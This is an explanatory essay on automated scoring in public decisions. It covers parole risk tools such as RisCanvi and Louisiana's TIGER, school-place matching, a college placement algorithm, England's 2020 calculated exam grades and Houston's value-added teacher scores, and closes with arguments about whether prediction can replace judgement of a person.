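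Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the formulas gives him, which resolves doubt in his favour, like an automatic appeal. Among people released in 2019, this rule wrongly flagged 28 per cent of those who did not reoffend, compared with 43 per cent for the basic models. But it missed 31 per cent of reoffenders, while the basic models missed 17 per cent. The rule replaces an arbitrary choice with an open one about which errors to prefer, and a government would have to defend that choice to the public. Singh and Castillo also want trained professionals to keep the power to overrule the score.

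### Discretion and prejudice

An official who can choose between lawful outcomes can favour some people over others. Between 2022 and 2025, New York's parole board released 46 per cent of white applicants and 33 per cent of people of colour, according to *Freedom Delayed, Justice Denied* (2025), a report by the NYU Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law. These raw figures do not prove prejudice, because the groups may differ in their offences or their records in prison.

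Abrams, Bertrand and Mullainathan found a way round this difficulty in Cook County, Illinois, where courts assign felony cases to judges at random. Each judge therefore gets a similar mix of black and white defendants. If all judges treated race the same way, the gap between black and white defendants' imprisonment rates would differ from judge to judge only by chance. The gap varied more than chance would explain, so some judges must have treated race differently from their colleagues, though the method can't identify which of them were fair.

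California's Legislative Analyst's Office found in *Promoting Equity in Parole Hearing Process* (2023) that parole commissioners and others in the process had too much discretion, which could allow bias. The parole board did not publish its results by race, so outsiders could not easily check for it.

A rule that officials write in advance and publish gives them less room for favouritism, and a family with no connections can read it as well as anyone else. But Sunstein accepts that an algorithm can perpetuate discrimination if its inputs or the outcome it predicts reflect discrimination, though he thinks a properly constructed one could do much to reduce it. The protection also depends on publication, because a prisoner cannot check a formula that a company keeps secret. Even if a parole board loses its discretion, police and prosecutors keep theirs, and their choices help create the criminal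 record that goes into the score.

### School places by deferred acceptance

A published rule works best when nobody has to predict anything. Boston and New York assign many school places by deferred acceptance, a procedure that the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described in 1962. It works from the families' rankings and the schools' published priorities, often with a lottery to break ties. Schools hold pupils provisionally until the procedure ends. Here is an example with three pupils and three schools that have one place each:

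| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina's choices | North | South | West |
| Ben's choices | North | West | South |
| Carla's choices | South | North | West |
| North's priorities | Carla | Ben | Amina |
| South's priorities | Amina | Carla | Ben |
| West's priorities | Ben | Amina | Carla |

1. Amina and Ben apply to North, and Carla applies to South. North holds Ben, who has higher priority, and rejects Amina. South holds Carla.
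2. Amina applies to South, where she has priority over Carla. South holds Amina and rejects Carla.
3. Carla applies to North, where she has priority over Ben. North holds Carla and rejects Ben.
4. Ben applies to West, which has a free place. Every pupil now has a school, so the places become final.

Amina goes to South, Ben to West and Carla to North. No pupil can complain that a school they preferred took somebody with lower priority.

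Families also cannot do better by lying about their preferences. Under the system Boston used until 2005, places became final in each round. North would have taken Ben and South would have taken Carla in the first round, leaving Amina with West, her last choice. She would have got into South if she had pretended to prefer it. Well-informed parents learned to rank schools tactically, and families who ranked honestly could lose out. Deferred acceptance protects those families, which supports the argument for rules, but the old system also followed a published rule, so publishing a rule does not make it fair.

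Deferred acceptance can also prevent swaps that students would prefer. Amina and Carla would each get their first choice if they swapped schools, and Ben would be at West either way. The procedure rules this out because Amina would then have a place at North ahead of Ben, who has higher priority there. Officials who adopt it have decided that his priority matters more than the two girls' preferences. They also set the priorities, and a priority for living nearby helps families who can afford homes near popular schools. But school assignment, unlike parole, doesn't require anyone to assess a person's character or predict their conduct, so its success only weakly supports automating parole.

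### When an official overrides a better system

If a system is more accurate than an official, letting her overrule it may make results worse. Suppose that in 1,000 yes-or-no cases the system is right 700 times and the official 650 times, and that they disagree about 250. One of them must be right in each disagreement, so the system is right in 150 of these cases and the official in 100. If she overrules the system every time they disagree, the institution makes 50 more mistakes than if it had always followed the system.

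But suppose she overrides the system only in the 40 cases where she is surest, and is right in 30 of them. The institution then makes 20 fewer mistakes, even though she is less accurate than the system overall. To justify a ban on overrides, its supporters therefore need evidence that officials cannot recognise the cases where the system is wrong. They suspect that officials feel sure far too often, and point out that each override is another point at which noise and prejudice can affect the result.

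Meehl proposed counting how often such hunches turn out right. A parole board can't easily check its hunches about the prisoners it refuses to release, but colleges can let students try a course and see whether they pass.

### A placement algorithm in seven colleges

Many American colleges use a test to decide which new students must take remedial courses, which cost money and do not count towards a degree. In *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students*, Bergman, Kopko and Rodríguez (2024) randomly assigned 12,526 students at community colleges in New York State to placement by the usual test score or by an algorithm. Neither the students nor their teachers knew which system had placed them.

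The algorithm was a simple formula for each college and subject. It used school grades, test scores and facts such as the number of years since leaving school to estimate a student's chance of getting at least a C in the college-level course. Students below a threshold went into a remedial course. The teaching staff chose the threshold from a spreadsheet that gave the expected results of each option. In a made-up example, the test puts 40 per cent of students into college-level English, and 60 per cent of those pass. With the algorithm and a threshold of 45 per cent, the college could put 75 per cent of students into the course and still expect 60 per cent of them to pass.

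This was possible because the tests were poor guides, especially in English, where scores typically explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in who passed. Adding school grades typically explained another 10 per cent, which still left most of the variation unexplained. Staff chose thresholds that would keep pass rates at their old level, so many more students went straight into college-level courses. The table gives the algorithm's effect in the first term, as a share of all students it placed:

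| Increase in percentage points | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Placed in a college-level course | 6.6 | 32 |
| Enrolled in one | 2.6 | 14 |
| Passed one | 1.9 | 7 |

On average, students placed by the algorithm attempted 1.1 fewer remedial credits and earned 0.56 more college credits, and the overall pass rate hardly changed. In every group studied, more students went into college-level courses. Black students gained more than white students in English, but Hispanic students gained less in maths.

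The researchers also knew where the algorithm and the test would each have placed every student, so they could compare the students on whom the two disagreed. Students whom only the algorithm would have put in college-level maths had a pass rate 10 percentage points higher than those whom only the test would have put there. In English the difference was 12 points. So the algorithm sent more students into the harder course and was also better at choosing them.

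This is good evidence for replacing a bad automatic rule with a better one. It does not show that software places students better than a teacher who has talked to them, because no teacher made the placements in either group. Some of the benefit came from sending fewer students to remedial courses. Bergman and colleagues estimate that only about 10 per cent of students benefit from remedial maths and 6 per cent from remedial English, so a college might get much of the gain by closing most of these courses. A wrong placement is less serious than a wrong parole decision, since the student usually loses some money and a term's work.

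### Speed and cost

Slow decisions can do harm too. In *‘It’s a Sham’* (2024), an interview with New York Focus, Shapiro complains that parole commissioners barely have time to read the case files. Each commissioner hears nearly 1,000 release cases a year, more than four every working day, on top of hundreds of other meetings. *Study shows parole process is inadequate and often biased*, an article in San Quentin News, says that vacancies and heavy workloads can cause backlogs, and that every state with discretionary parole holds many prisoners past their eligibility dates. Faster hearings would not free them all, because some were denied parole at a hearing.

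Hiring more people is expensive, and software can process files much faster than a commissioner can. In *AI to Advance Criminal Justice Reform*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) argues that reforms often stall because they ask overworked staff to examine each case more closely, and that New York City cannot afford to hire enough people to do this.

Software is cheap only if somebody has already collected good data. The college algorithm cost $140 more per student than the test in its first year, largely because staff had to type in school records by hand. It cost about $40 per student to run, while students saved an average of $150 each. In Catalonia, classifying past prisoners as reoffenders or not took so much work that the prison service had trained RisCanvi on only about 1,000 releases. The prisons are supposed to assess every inmate every six months, but often do not. An institution with too few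 staff to make decisions may also struggle to keep a system's records up to date.

Speed also benefits some people more than others. A prisoner the board would release gains months of freedom from a quick decision, but one it would refuse gains little and may lose his only chance to explain himself. Speed is therefore a better argument for automatic approvals than for automatic refusals. If everyone refused by software gets a proper appeal, much of the time saved is lost.

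### Comparing systems with real institutions

*Algorithm v. Algorithm* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) argues that automated systems should be compared with existing officials and institutions, rather than with the careful official with time to listen whom critics of automation often describe. People forget things, get tired and have prejudices, and groups add faults such as groupthink. Human decisions can also be as hard to explain as a computer's. If a parole panel skims a file and refuses release in a few standard phrases, it is unfair to reject software for falling short of an ideal panel.

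In *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), a summary for The Regulatory Review, Coglianese and Lai say that governments should automate a decision only if officials can state the goal precisely and have relevant, up-to-date data. Officials must then check that the system improves on what it replaces. The goal is easy to state precisely for school assignment but may not be for parole, because parole boards may consider more than risk and seldom say how much weight they give to anything else. In The Marshall Project's *In Defense of Risk-Assessment Tools*, Adam Neufeld, a former US government official, also wants algorithms judged against what they would replace, "the very imperfect status quo", but he wants people to set the goals and work alongside the tools.

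The same standard applies to the software, so the comparison should use the tool a government would actually install. When Singh and Castillo tested RisCanvi on people released in 2019, it missed 84 per cent of those who reoffended, although it had been in use for a decade. An institution could also improve the way its people work. Uhl points out that a judge can be the harshest in the district without knowing it, because judges assume their colleagues do the same. Nguyen and Ridgeway designed their comparisons to give judges feedback on how their sentences differ from their colleagues', which would leave the sentencing to the judges.

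## What happened when scores settled grades, parole and teachers' jobs?

Coglianese and Lai argue that automated systems should be compared with real officials. If so, the comparison should also use real systems. In three well-documented cases, a score decided the outcome or nearly did. England's exam regulator calculated grades for pupils who could not sit their exams. Louisiana barred prisoners from parole because of a risk score. Houston's school district pushed out teachers whose pupils' test results had improved too slowly. England dropped its system within days and Houston after several years, while Louisiana has kept its own.

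### England's calculated grades

In March 2020 the British government closed schools because of the pandemic and cancelled that summer's GCSE and A-level exams. Universities choose most of their English students by A-level grades, so pupils still needed results. In *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier*, the education secretary, Gavin Williamson (2020), asked the exam regulator, Ofqual, for calculated grades based on schools' judgements of their pupils. He wanted one approach for every school and, as far as possible, a similar spread of grades to earlier years. Pupils could appeal if the process had used the wrong data or misapplied the method, but they could not appeal against a teacher's judgement. Those who thought they deserved better could sit an exam after schools reopened.

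Ofqual (2020) accepted the aim in April and opened a consultation on the method. In every subject, it asked teachers for the grade each pupil would most likely have got and a ranking of the pupils. The teachers' grades were generous. They would have raised the share of A-level grades at A* or A from 25.2 per cent in 2019 to 37.7 per cent, according to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Some schools had also been more generous than others, which would have been unfair to pupils at the stricter ones. For most classes, therefore, Ofqual kept the teachers' rankings and discarded their grades.

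For one A-level subject at one school, the method worked like this:

1. The exam boards took the school's results in the subject for the previous three years and worked out what share of pupils had reached each grade.
2. They built a national table from past results. It sorted pupils into ten bands by their average GCSE result and gave each band's chances of reaching each A-level grade. In Ofqual's example, 79 per cent of the top band got at least an A, compared with 7 per cent of the fifth band.
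3. They used this table to predict results for the school's earlier pupils and for its 2020 pupils. If the 2020 pupils had better GCSEs, the boards raised the school's expected grades.
4. They handed out the expected grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.
5. They adjusted the grade boundaries nationally so that each subject's total matched a prediction for the whole country. Pupils closest to a boundary moved first.

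The formula for the third step is

P = c + r × (q − p)

where P is the predicted share of this year's class at a given grade or above, and c is the share of earlier pupils who reached it. The national table predicts a share q for this year's class and p for the earlier pupils. The factor r is the share of pupils with GCSE records on file, taking whichever is lower, the share for this year or for the earlier years.

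Suppose 20 pupils at a school were due to take history, and 60 had taken it in the previous three years. If this year's GCSE results are like those of the earlier pupils, q equals p and the school's past results carry over unchanged:

| Grade | Earlier pupils | Share of earlier pupils | This year's pupils, by rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 3 | 5% | 1st |
| A | 9 | 15% | 2nd to 4th |
| B | 18 | 30% | 5th to 10th |
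| C | 15 | 25% | 11th to 15th |
| D | 9 | 15% | 16th to 18th |
| E | 3 | 5% | 19th |
| U (fail) | 3 | 5% | 20th |

The pupil ranked 20th fails because three of the 60 earlier pupils failed. He fails even if his teacher expected him to get a D, and even if all three failures happened three years ago under a teacher who has since left.

The last pupil might fail even in a stronger class. Suppose the national table predicts that 98 per cent of this year's class will pass, compared with 96 per cent of the earlier pupils, and that every pupil has a GCSE record. The school's expected pass rate rises from 95 to 97 per cent, or 19.4 pupils out of 20. That rounds to 19, so the last pupil still fails unless the national adjustment raises his grade. His own GCSE results affect his grade only by changing the prediction for the class. In Ofqual's own worked example, a class of 35, the last pupil also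 gets a U.

In emails published by Schools Week (2021), one writer warned before the results came out that the method would judge pupils "on their schools' prior attainment and not on individual merit". The writer also worried about schools that had been improving.

Small classes got different treatment, because a handful of past results predicts very little. Ofqual measured the size of a class by the harmonic mean of its current and past numbers:

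H = 1 / (0.5 / current pupils + 0.5 / earlier pupils)

Ofqual used the teachers' grades if H was below 5, the statistical model's spread of grades if H was above 15, and a blend of the two in between. The class of 20 with 60 earlier pupils has an H of 30, so its spread of grades comes from the model. A class of 8 with 24 earlier pupils has an H of 12, and the teachers' grades get 30 per cent of the weight. A class of 3 with 9 earlier pupils has an H of 4.5, so the pupil ranked last gets the grade his teacher predicted.

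Keeping teachers' grades for small classes made statistical sense, but it let generous grades through only in some subjects and schools. In German, 70 per cent of schools had classes small enough to keep the teachers' grades, and the share of grades at A* or A rose by 13.3 percentage points from 2019. In psychology, only 8 per cent of schools had classes that small, and the share rose by 0.5 points. Private schools have many small classes, and about 8 per cent of their A-level entries were in classes that kept the teachers' grades, compared with 0.6 per cent at sixth-form colleges, which are large state colleges for pupils aged 16 to 18. Ofqual could have offset the generosity by lowering grades further in larger classes, but it thought that would be unfair to the pupils in them.

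On 13 August pupils received their results. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) shows that the method lowered 39.1 per cent of the teachers' A-level grades, left 58.7 per cent unchanged and raised 2.2 per cent. Most of the lowered grades fell by one grade. But most pupils take three A levels, and about two-thirds of all A-level students had at least one grade lowered.

Much of this followed from the target that Williamson had set. Getting from the teachers' grades to the national totals of 13 August took a net reduction of about 41 steps for every 100 grades, where one step is a fall of one grade, such as from A to B. A panel of examiners with the same target would have had to make the same net reduction. The model determined which pupils' grades were lowered, based on their schools' past results.

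Ofqual defended the model's accuracy. When it tested the method on 2019 data, more than 90 per cent of students came within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. It also found that the chance of an exact match was broadly similar to the reliability of ordinary marking. But the test assumed that schools had ranked their pupils correctly, and in 2020 nobody could know whether they had. Ofqual also found no evidence of systematic bias against disadvantaged pupils, and according to its *Annex Q* (2020) the method adjusted grades by similar amounts across social groups, though individual pupils could still get wrong grades.

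The government gave way on 17 August, after protests by pupils. Every pupil now got the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, which in 97.8 per cent of cases meant the teacher's grade. The share of A-level grades at A* or A ended up at 38.1 per cent:

| Percentage of A-level grades at A* or A | 2019 exams | Calculated grades, 2020 | Final grades, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All schools and colleges | 25.2 | 27.6 | 38.1 |
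| Private schools | 43.3 | 48.7 | 60.4 |
| State comprehensives | 19.5 | 22.1 | 32.7 |
| Sixth-form colleges | 21.9 | 22.0 | 31.5 |

The model had widened the gap between private schools and sixth-form colleges from 21 points to 27, and it grew to 29 when grades went back to teachers' judgement. This is partly because private-school pupils are more often close to an A. Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* found that average grades across the whole range rose most at schools with weaker past results, where grades had more room to rise.

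The episode changed policy for the following year. In *Letter from Dame Glenys Stacey to Rt Hon Gavin Williamson CBE MP* (2020), Stacey told Williamson that Ofqual would put public confidence ahead of its better-known duty to maintain standards. When the pandemic stopped exams again, teachers assessed their own pupils under the Department for Education's *Direction issued to Ofqual* (2021).

### Louisiana's TIGER score

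Researchers at Louisiana State University built the state's risk tool, TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry), with the corrections department about a decade ago, using a $1.75 million federal grant. One of its creators, the lawyer Keith Nordyke, told ProPublica that prisons were meant to find the people most likely to reoffend and give them extensive counselling, therapy and job training.

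Prison officials previously used a 13-question form. LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021) puts the form's accuracy at 62 per cent and TIGER's at 80 per cent or more, based on what happened to over 100,000 people released across 15 years. These figures come from TIGER's developers. A prisoner would want to know what share of harmless people TIGER rates as risky, but the article doesn't give that figure.

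The parole board began using TIGER scores in 2018, and at first they helped some people get out. Law students at the university cited low scores to the board as a reason for release. Andrew Hundley had gone to prison for life at 15 for second-degree murder. In 2016, before the state adopted the tool, his lawyers had a TIGER score calculated for his hearing, and he won parole after 19 years. LSU credits TIGER with helping to cut the prison population by almost a quarter, but the tool's effect is hard to judge because the state also made many more prisoners eligible for parole in 2017.

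The score depends mostly on a prisoner's past, including his crimes, work history, age at first arrest, any marijuana convictions and whether he has ever had parole revoked. None of the inputs concerns what he has done in prison to change. That matters less if the score only decides who gets counselling, since someone with a bad record may need more of it. Some of the inputs also depend on where a person grew up. Megan Stevenson, an economist and criminal justice professor, told ProPublica that black and white Americans use illegal drugs at about the same rate, but police arrest black people for it more often.

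In 2024 Louisiana made the score binding through *SB5* (Louisiana Legislature, 2024), a bill by the Republican senator Patrick McMath that Governor Jeff Landry signed in March. Prisoners rated moderate or high risk can no longer come before the parole board. About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, have such a rating, though some of them could not have applied for parole anyway. Seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica that no other state automatically excludes people from parole in this way.

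Calvin Alexander was due to have a parole hearing in September 2024. He was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and had served more than half of a 20-year sentence for drug offences. In prison he had trained for a trade, taken anger management classes and signed up for drug treatment, and he had no recent disciplinary offences. Two months before the hearing, prison officials wrote that TIGER had rated him a moderate risk and that he was no longer eligible. Parole violations weigh heavily in the score, and decades earlier he had violated parole by drinking and staying out after curfew. Officials told him he could do nothing to change his score.

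Alonzo Allen had the same rating and a similar record, but his hearing took place in 2021, when the score was still advisory. He was serving 40 years for drug offences and carrying a gun, and his parole had been revoked twice. The prison warden told the board that Allen had worked hard on his addictions and had kept taking classes after they stopped earning him time off his sentence. One board member asked, "Is it possible that this instrument might be wrong?" Allen said it was. The board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was working full time as a truck driver and had not violated his parole.

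One man's success can't show that the score was wrong, because many people with a moderate rating never reoffend. No one knows what Alexander would have done, either. But the board learned things about Allen that TIGER did not measure and could weigh them against the score. The new law prevented it from doing the same for Alexander.

Three former board members, including the retired judge Tony Marabella, had no objection to TIGER as one factor among many. But even before the law changed, some of their colleagues refused to parole anyone rated above low risk. A prisoner's chances under the advisory score therefore depended partly on who sat on his panel, the kind of inconsistency that supporters of binding scores complain about. The law removed this inconsistency by denying parole to everyone rated above low risk.

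McMath said he wanted a more efficient system because the board was receiving so many hopeless applications that the most deserving prisoners had to wait. That doesn't fit well with the board's annual reports, which show that the number of cases it heard fell by 40 per cent between 2016 and 2023. Landry argued that early release insults victims and sends unreformed criminals back into the community. ProPublica answers him with the state's own figures, in which 22.2 per cent of people released on parole returned to crime within five years, compared with 40.3 per cent of those who served their full sentences. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because a parole board tries to release the safer prisoners, who should do better even if parole itself has no effect.

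Paroles fell steeply, from an average of 32 a month in 2023 to six a month after August 2024. In Landry's first two years the numbers were:

| | Two years before Landry | Landry's first two years |
|---|---|---|
| Parole hearings | 1,785 | 714 |
| Prisoners paroled | 858 | 185 |
| Paroles per 100 hearings | 48 | 26 |

If the board had kept releasing 48 of every 100 people it heard, 714 hearings would have led to about 343 paroles. About three-quarters of the fall in paroles therefore came from holding fewer hearings, and the rest from a lower release rate. The lower rate is surprising, since for most of this period the law was supposed to limit hearings to low-risk prisoners with good records. But Landry had appointed five of the seven board members, and the board's director, Francis Abbott, says more of the remaining prisoners had committed violent or sexual crimes.

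The score explains only part of the drop in hearings. According to the Louisiana Legislature, prisoners must also go 36 months without a major disciplinary offence, up from one year, and complete courses and any drug treatment they need. The 2017 reforms had produced a surge of eligible prisoners, and by 2020 most of them had left. From August to mid-December 2024, the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of a risk score. At the old rate of release, those hearings would have led to about 34 paroles, or seven or eight a month, while the monthly total had fallen by 26. This estimate is rough because prisoners with higher ratings may have had worse chances than average, and the count omits anyone whose hearing the board never scheduled.

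A prisoner who does get a hearing now needs a unanimous vote, and if he loses, he must wait five years instead of two to apply again. A separate law, enacted from the Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 9* (2024), restricted eligibility, and the state ended parole for almost everyone who commits a crime after 1 August 2024.

Louisiana's binding parole score may be unconstitutional. The US Constitution forbids laws that increase the punishment for a crime after it was committed. Sonja Starr, a law professor, told ProPublica that tying parole to a score a prisoner cannot improve appears to do that. ProPublica's later reports on Louisiana's parole system do not mention a court case about this.

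In 2025 the legislature made an exception for prisoners who are in the country illegally. According to ProPublica, a new panel can parole them so that the federal government can deport them, and it can ignore both the risk score and the disciplinary rule. In August the panel released nine men after considering each case for a few minutes. One had served less than two years of a 13-year sentence for negligent homicide and obstruction of justice.

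*Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) reports that Landry proposed a corrections budget of $798 million, 9 per cent more after inflation than the state spent in the last budget before he took office. The Crime and Justice Institute, a research organisation, predicts that the rollback of parole will double the prison population by 2034 and require about $2 billion of new prisons. By early 2026 the population had risen by only about 1,700, from roughly 28,000. The forecast covers the end of parole for new crimes as well as the use of the score, so it does not show how much the score alone costs.

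### Houston's value-added scores

Between 2010 and 2015, many American states passed laws requiring schools to judge teachers partly by objective measures such as pupils' test results, according to Education Week (2017). Houston's school district bought a system called EVAAS from the software company SAS in 2011, Courthouse News reports. EVAAS is a value-added model, designed to isolate a teacher's effect on how much her pupils improve.

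In simplified terms, SAS compared the growth in a teacher's pupils' test scores with the state average for the same grade or course. It then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate was. A result of 2 or more put the teacher "well above" expectations, and a result below −2 put her "well below". Suppose growth is 3 points below the average for two teachers' pupils. If the standard error is 2 for the first teacher and 1.2 for the second, their results are −1.5 and −2.5. The first teacher rates "below" and the second "well below", even though their pupils' growth was the same, because the second estimate is more certain.

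Formally, the score counted for half of a teacher's appraisal in the first years and 30 per cent later, alongside ratings of her teaching and professional conduct. The district's other policies made it matter much more. In 2012 the school board made low value-added scores a reason for not renewing a contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15 per cent of "ineffective" teachers, whom it identified by their EVAAS scores, and judged principals partly on whether the district met that goal. The district fell far short of the goal, but it removed 20 to 25 per cent of these teachers in each of the three school years from 2011 to 2014. The teachers also alleged that supervisors had to match their ratings of classroom teaching to the EVAAS scores, which the district denied. If the allegation was true, the supervisors' ratings were no longer an independent check on the scores.

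The teachers' union and several teachers sued. In his *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas considered whether the case should go to trial. The Constitution requires a public employer to follow a fair procedure before taking away a job to which a teacher has a legal right. Teachers facing dismissal could present evidence and question witnesses at a hearing, but they couldn't check their scores. SAS kept its formulas and software secret from both the teachers and the district, and the district did not audit the results. Even the teachers' expert, who had much more access to the system than any teacher, could not reproduce the scores.

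Mistakes were also hard to correct. The district told teachers that changing one person's data would mean paying SAS to rerun the whole analysis, which could change everyone else's score. Smith concluded that a teacher could not be sure of her own score without the data behind all the others.

Smith compared the case with one in which the government had dismissed two air traffic controllers over drug tests and destroyed the samples. An appeals court had ruled that the controllers were entitled to test the samples themselves. Smith thought the teachers had a stronger case, since scientists agree on how to find cocaine in urine but not on how to measure good teaching. The district replied that a hearing officer was free to disregard the score. Smith wrote that this claim "beggars belief" given the district's targets.

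Smith therefore refused to throw out the claim about unfair procedure, but he rejected all the teachers' other claims, including the argument that the scores were too poor a measure to be a rational basis for dismissal. One of the teachers' experts had accepted that the scores correlate with a teacher's effect on test results, and the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". Courts in Florida and Tennessee had rejected similar complaints. The District Court left schools free to dismiss teachers by formula, as long as teachers have a meaningful way to check the calculation.

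The district ended its contract with SAS in 2016 and settled the case in October 2017, before trial. According to the AFT, the national teachers' union, the district agreed to restrict its use of value-added scores, set up a panel that included teachers to discuss appraisals, and pay $237,000 in legal costs. The settlement ended dismissals based on the scores because, according to a union statement that the education historian Ravitch (2017) republished in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston*, the district had no supplier willing or able to meet the court's standard.

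### What the cases share

A pupil in England, a prisoner in Louisiana and a teacher in Houston could each have been an exception, but none had a good way to prove it. The pupil could show that the exam board had used the wrong data, but the appeal rules Williamson set out gave him no way to show that he was better than the pupils who had failed before him. Alexander, the prisoner, had certificates and a clean record, but nobody with the power to release him would look at them. The Houston teachers got a hearing but could not test the main evidence against them.

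The important choices in these cases are on record, though critics often accuse officials of hiding behind such tools. Williamson published his letter, Louisiana's legislators voted for the bar on parole, and Houston's school board wrote down how many low-scoring teachers it wanted to lose. Other people could have chosen differently with the same software.

England's grading failed in 2020 mainly because it was rushed and because it aimed to keep national results close to those of earlier years. Exam boards also use statistical predictions to keep national standards steady in an ordinary year, but each pupil's grade then depends on what the pupil writes in the exam. In 2020 there were no exams. Ofqual had no time to train teachers across the country to grade to a common standard, and it published the full method only on results day. With more time, schools could have set common tasks and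 sent samples of the work to outside examiners. Ministers would still have had to choose between marking many pupils down and accepting much higher results, because teachers' grades were generous.

In Louisiana the cause was a political decision. In 2024 legislators changed what a moderate TIGER rating led to, but the tool itself stayed the same. They could have excluded Alexander without a computer, by barring anyone who had ever violated parole. Repealing the rule about risk scores would still leave the stricter disciplinary rule, the unanimous vote requirement and the new board members in place.

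Houston's trouble came from the system's design and its contract. Publishing the formula and letting an independent expert rerun it on the data would have met most of Smith's objection. It would not have made the scores a good measure of teaching, and the board would still have had to defend a cutoff of −2 that separates a teacher at −1.99 from one at −2.01.

Automation made it easy to apply one rule to many people at once without meeting any of them. In England, it also made the damage easier to undo. Ofqual had kept the teachers' grades, so the government could reverse about 280,000 reductions with one announcement, four days after the results came out. Louisiana has no comparable set of decisions to restore. If a court struck down the bar, the parole board would have to start hearing the cases it had turned away, and some of those prisoners are old and ill.

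## Can a prediction replace a judgement about a person?

A better tool might have given a lower risk rating to Calvin Alexander, the Louisiana prisoner who lost his parole hearing because of a risk score. Many critics would still object to letting the rating decide. They think a decision about a person requires judgement, and that even an accurate prediction is not a judgement.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* that people ought not to give computers the task of making judicial decisions. He accepted that computers can make such decisions and may sometimes get them right, but he objected that they would reach even a correct decision "on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry, 2024, *Judging Computation*). Just Tech's summary of the book, also titled *Computer Power and Human Reason*, explains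 that he distinguished deciding, which a program can do, from choosing, which takes judgement.

The passage states a conclusion more than it argues for one. In steps, the argument might go like this:

1. Decisions such as sentencing, parole and grading serve several purposes, among them desert (what a person deserves for what he did), reform, safety, merit and encouragement.
2. A prediction addresses at most one of these purposes.
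3. An institution owes each person consideration of his or her own case.
4. A formula cannot weigh a fact that nobody recorded.
5. So a prediction should not settle the decision.

### Several purposes and one number

Sentencing and parole have several purposes. *Beyond "Fairness"* (Sabera, 2025) lists preventing crime, reforming offenders and doing justice. But some decisions have only one purpose. New York's bail law concerns whether a defendant will return to court, and the New York colleges that tried a placement algorithm mainly wanted to know who would pass the harder course. The argument that a prediction can't replace a judgement is weak in such cases, because the institution has asked for a prediction.

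A government could try to cover more purposes by forecasting reoffending, employment and drug use, and giving each a weight. People would still have to choose the weights, and what somebody deserves can't be forecast, because it depends on what they have already done. Someone who deserves more punishment can also pose less risk. In New York's parole records, released murderers were less likely than released burglars to be arrested for violence, so a board that considered only this risk would tend to release the murderers first. Some people would accept that, but defending it requires an argument about punishment, which a more accurate forecast doesn't provide.

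A formula can serve several purposes if people write it to do so. Legislators can argue, for example, about how much the offence and the criminal record should each count in sentencing guidelines. Wang and colleagues contrast this kind of rule-making with machine learning that aims only at accurate prediction. Such machine learning appears to take the politics out of policy, because the resulting rule looks like a fact about the world rather than somebody's choice. So the objection about purposes applies to deciding by prediction, not to other kinds of formula.

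### What an institution owes each person

*Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) defines individual justice as assessing a case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns distinguishes this from consistency and non-discrimination, and argues that only human judgement can provide it. A risk score cannot meet this standard, because it generalises from other people. *The Death of the Legal Subject* (Geddes, 2022) similarly concludes that prediction from whole populations is incompatible with the law's commitment to individualised justice.

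The legal scholar Frederick Schauer doubted that human judgement is so different from prediction. In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), according to a review by Stein, he argued that people can't avoid generalising and that assessments which seem individual often aren't. A parole commissioner who is impressed that a prisoner has trained as a welder is relying on a belief about how men with a trade usually behave. Liu and Liang (2020) give the example of working out whether two people are in a relationship. What one says to the other is better evidence than their standing together, but only because it makes a relationship more likely. Schauer added that a sound generalisation may be fairer than the judgement of an official who relies on worse evidence. "Generalization disempowers individual discretion when discretion is not to be trusted," he told the Harvard Gazette (2003).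 He did not defend generalisations that lacked evidence, and he counted racial profiling at airports among these.

Schauer is right that nobody can judge people without generalising, so individual justice in Binns's strict sense would rule out parole boards as well. But a hearing can still bring out facts that the score left out. Suppose 100 prisoners have the same score and 40 of them would reoffend. At one man's hearing, the board learns a fact about him that is true of only 3 of those 40, but of 27 of the other 60. Of the 30 men it is true of, 3 would reoffend, so his risk is 10 per cent, not 40. The board is still generalising, but from people who resemble him more closely, so it would be wrong to rely on the score in his case even though the score is accurate for the whole group.

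Jorgensen (2021) argues in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* that this matters morally because deliberately harming someone requires more than fair confidence that the harm is justified. The confidence must also be resilient, meaning that further evidence would be unlikely to overturn it, and more serious harms require more resilience. By this standard, a prisoner has a strong claim to a hearing before a board refuses parole, while a student has hardly any claim to one before an adviser phones to offer help.

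Jorgensen thinks that to treat someone as an individual, the state must be able to justify its procedures to each person subject to them. She rejects the view that it means tailoring the decision closely to the person, since a tool with 137 inputs already does that. Her view leads her to three conditions for using a fact to predict crime. People must be able to control the fact, they must be able to find out that it counts, and if using it imposes extra burdens that people can't avoid, it must bring those same people greater benefits. She suspects that few uses of prediction in criminal law would meet them.

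Alexander could have avoided his old parole violations, so the score seems to meet the condition about control. But he couldn't have known that a formula would one day use them to keep him from a hearing.

Sabera thinks Jorgensen concedes too much. COMPAS includes questions about a person's friends and how often he feels discouraged. He may seem able to control these things, but someone from a poor, high-crime area is more likely to have friends with arrest records. In Sabera's view, courts should punish people only for what they have done, and never more harshly because of a prediction. This principle is harder to apply to parole. If a man deserved his 20-year sentence, a board that makes him serve all of it hasn't punished him more than he deserved, even if it did so because of a bad forecast.

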